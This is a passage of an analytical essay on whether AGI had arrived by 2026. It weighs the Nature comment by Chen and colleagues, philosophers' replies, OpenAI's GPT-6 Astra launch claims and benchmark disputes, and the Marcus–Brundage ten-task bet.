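Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who dates AGI to the first large language models, tells Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. He separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general but not very good. Someone who used to require breadth for AGI and now requires exceptional ability has changed the standard, whatever the tests show.

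### The Nature comment of February 2026

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, makes the most careful published argument that AGI already exists. It concludes that current language models have general intelligence. Its four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science.

They argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. We talk to other people, watch them solve problems and conclude, without looking inside their heads, that they are intelligent, because that best explains what they do. Chen and colleagues want the same evidence to count for machines.

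They start from a common definition, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes: a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that clear cases are enough to work with. People have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. Instead of one decisive test, they use three levels of evidence, which Johnson describes:

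- the Turing-test level, with basic literacy and adequate conversation
- the expert level, with gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- the superhuman level, with revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be necessary because hardly any human reaches it. There is now some evidence of AI performance at the third level too. In September, OpenAI published a proof by one of its internal models that addresses the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

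Several moderately good signs can add up to a strong case, provided they are reasonably independent. But Olympiad problems, PhD-level questions and conversation are all given to the model as text, in short sessions, and developers train for all three. A model's success at them is therefore weaker evidence that it could do a month of work in an unfamiliar office than the same success would be for a person.

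Chen and colleagues argue most convincingly against objections that hold machines to a higher standard than people. A model needn't know everything or master every field, because no individual does. Most people would also not meet a requirement to beat the median in ten faculties at once. Models sometimes make things up, but people confidently report false memories. Models also lack bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without being any less intelligent, and we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio.

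On autonomy, they compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence requires goals of one's own. It doesn't address OpenAI's charter, which makes autonomy part of AGI, and it is hard to reconcile with their own definition, since running a project unprompted is a cognitive task that people do.

They also deny that slow learning counts against a model, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but Chollet would ask which of the two would learn an unfamiliar game faster, and on his definition the answer matters more than how well they play now. Their argument therefore works only if AGI is defined by performance rather than by learning.

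### Replies to the comment

Several readers thought the comment changed its standard. Daniel Story, in the discussion at Daily Nous, points out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it bias to require the human abilities that involve a body. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects to a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The phrase "a human" is also ambiguous. If it means one individual, a model that knows more than anyone alive can still fall short, because any healthy adult can learn a new job over several weeks and remember it. If it means people in general, the model has to match all of them, and the argument that no individual can do everything no longer applies.

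The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing in the same discussion, disputes the comparison with how we judge other people. A big enough look-up table could answer anything typed on a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. What we know about the source of the behaviour also matters. A glance at fruit in a grocery store is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be enough if you knew that many people had been making convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelf.

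This fits the Bayesian calculation closely. When a stranger talks sensibly, there is hardly any chance that they lack general intelligence. Sensible talk from a language model is weaker evidence, because engineers built it to produce human-sounding text, but success on new kinds of problem can make up the difference. Biting an imitation apple reveals that it is fake, and unfamiliar tasks test a model in a similar way. If a model keeps succeeding at tasks that neither it nor its makers had seen, anyone who says it is only imitating intelligence has to explain that success too. They can't appeal to a look-up table, since a table of the required size couldn't exist.

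*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to Nature, goes further than Maudlin. Chen and colleagues treat minds and models as two black boxes and compare their outputs, and Vannacci calls this symmetry "fictitious". Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, the source of our concept of intelligence, and science can't yet fully explain it. People designed language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. Anyone claiming AGI would have to show that the mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour.

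No machine could meet that condition, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. By the same reasoning, if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, we would have to conclude that nobody had been intelligent. But explaining how something works, as biologists have done with digestion, doesn't usually make it any less real.

Someone can also know how a model was trained without knowing what the training produced. Evolution shaped the brain by rewarding survival, but knowing that tells us little about how people do algebra. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says in Johnson's article that researchers have no detailed account of how models' abilities arise. Vannacci acknowledges that retracing a model's steps is difficult, but attributes the difficulty only to complexity.

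Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the whole method. He finds the definition circular, since "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that need intelligence. He also finds it too broad, just as "a yellowish metal" is too broad a definition of gold because it fits pyrite. He argues that a definition that can't separate real intelligence from a simulation is useless for showing that a machine has real intelligence. For Feser, skill at mathematics or science is only a result of intelligence, which consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

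He then argues that we already know AI lacks this. We know stage magicians use sleight of hand, so however good the show is, we don't consider whether real magic is the best explanation. Computers likewise, he says, respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, and better training just makes the simulation more convincing.

The charge of circularity has some force, but a list of tasks would answer it. The comparison with magic assumes what Feser needs to prove. A magician only pretends to saw an assistant in half, but a machine that "simulates" solving an equation still produces a correct solution. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like the sawing or the solving. Because no behaviour could count for or against Feser's view, it has no bearing on definitions of AGI that concern only what a system can do.

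One commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* raises a more practical difficulty, which is that someone has to say what "it" is before asking whether "it" is intelligent. It could be GPT-4 or GPT-5, one conversation or all of them, and the commenter suspects that marketing decides what counts as one system. This matters for AGI claims because people can easily mistake evidence about one system for evidence about another. The AGI Society notes that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI used afterwards to formalise and verify the result. The proof is impressive evidence about OpenAI's research, but not about the product that people were calling AGI that week.

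### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to another outlet quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

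Brockman had been just as imprecise about AGI in an interview before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't happened that way. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He also came close to offering a criterion, describing a system that can learn from its user and adapt to their needs, either by changing its internal weights or by writing notes. *A Definition of AGI*, however, gives no credit for long-term memory to notes kept in an outside tool.

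On September 6, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He plainly does, which doesn't make the claim false but is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

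The AGI Society found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase leaves a lot unspecified. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age which humans it refers to, what Astra is supposed to be smarter at, and with what tools. She doesn't think the public evidence shows AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by.

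ARC Prize, whose benchmark gave Astra its most striking result, said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Ben Goertzel, who helped spread the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a weak criticism of a system that only has to match people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's own chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

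Some critics doubted the scores themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of the announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and the published version 99.9%, and that OpenAI briefly changed a hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, spoke to Fortune (2026) about "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical report omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test.

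The change on ARC-AGI-3 probably has a fairly innocent explanation. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, for different levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI notes in its announcement that it reports the best score at any effort level. Choosing the best of six settings makes a model look better, but it hardly matters here because the lowest of the six scores was 96.7%.

A more serious problem for the claim is that Astra didn't lead on every test. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, OpenAI's own table lists Astra at 61.2, Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Fable 5.1 also beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. If AGI is defined by breadth, these results make Fable 5.1 the stronger candidate, yet Brockman and Huang made their claim about Astra. Since then, Claude Fable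 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon have both scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so any conclusion drawn from Astra's result on that test now applies to them as well.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. For some of the oldest, including Turing's, it could cite results only from earlier GPT models. Applying the main definitions of AGI to the evidence on Astra gives the following:

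| Definition | Evidence that would count | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Results in a weighted sample of simulated environments | None | Open, since nobody has located the human level |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Quick learning of many kinds of skill | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Met for small games, open for the rest |
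| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in ten domains | No published profile; Astra lost what it learned when its game runs ended | Probably fails on long-term memory |
| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Percentiles against a large sample of adults | None | Open |
| "Competent" in Levels of AGI | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Outstanding in mathematics; few direct comparisons with people | Plausible but unproven |
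| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous work that beats people's in most of the economy | 41.4% on AutomationBench; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam in OpenAI's run, 42.6% on the public leaderboard | Not shown |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | Nobody has specified it | No agreed measure | None possible yet |
| Chen and colleagues | Conversation and expert-level results in several fields | 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier; 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions | Met |
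| Relative to stated tasks and budget (Majumdar) | A claim that states them, and results to match | Brockman and Huang stated neither | Neither true nor false as worded |

Only one standard clearly supports the claim that AGI has arrived, and its proponents believe models had already met it seven months before Astra. Brockman and Huang may have had a similar standard in mind, but then September did not mark the arrival of AGI.

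Most of the open verdicts remain open because the tests have not been run. A team of graders would need some weeks to give Astra the ten-domain examination, and the results would show whether its memory is still the obstacle. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes across sessions and search its earlier work, so its scores with and without tools might differ a good deal.

The evidence on whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter is mixed. AutomationBench measures whether an agent can complete business workflows that run across several applications, and Astra fails more than half of them. Astra passes most of Agents' Last Exam in one set of results and less than half in the other. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below Sol in Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. None of these tests includes physical work, which the charter's wording doesn't exclude.

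### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus answered Huang with a definite standard that he and Miles Brundage had agreed on in December 2024. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was much more optimistic about AI than Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Both accept that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

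They expect four of the tasks of ordinary adults, two of experts and four of the most proficient humans. In the order of their list, that gives:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
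- **The most proficient humans:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide. They may allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work to adapt a system to each task, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics. Their list therefore specifies much of how a system would be evaluated, including a budget and a pass mark, which is more than the claims it responds to specified.

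To pass, a system that managed all six of the ordinary and expert tasks would still need to do two of the last four, and almost nobody could do two of those. By this standard, practically every human lacks general intelligence. Chen and colleagues object to this kind of demand.

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, according to a forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*. An anonymous news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, has him crediting Astra with one or two a few days later. The evidence is strongest for these tasks:

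- **Video games.** Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result is close to what the bet describes, but those games are small and wait for each move, and "almost any new video game" includes fast ones with long stories.
- **Checking proofs.** Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. Under a later clarification of the bet, a system has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without a single failure.
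- **Scientific discovery.** The Navier–Stokes solution itself is the obvious candidate. The judges would have to decide whether a result in mathematics counts as a scientific discovery and how much people contributed.

Invented facts are still an obstacle to the obituaries and the legal briefs, and the bet requires briefs with no invented cases. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, while Live Science reports 51% from Artificial Analysis. The two tests must be measuring very different things, and neither used obituaries or briefs.

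Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped to write *A Definition of AGI* and then answered Huang with a list that partly describes superintelligence. The dates don't support this, since the list is almost a year older than the definition. But Marcus has endorsed two standards that can give different results. A system could get full marks in all ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* without making Marcus lose his bet, because none of those domains requires a prize-winning book.
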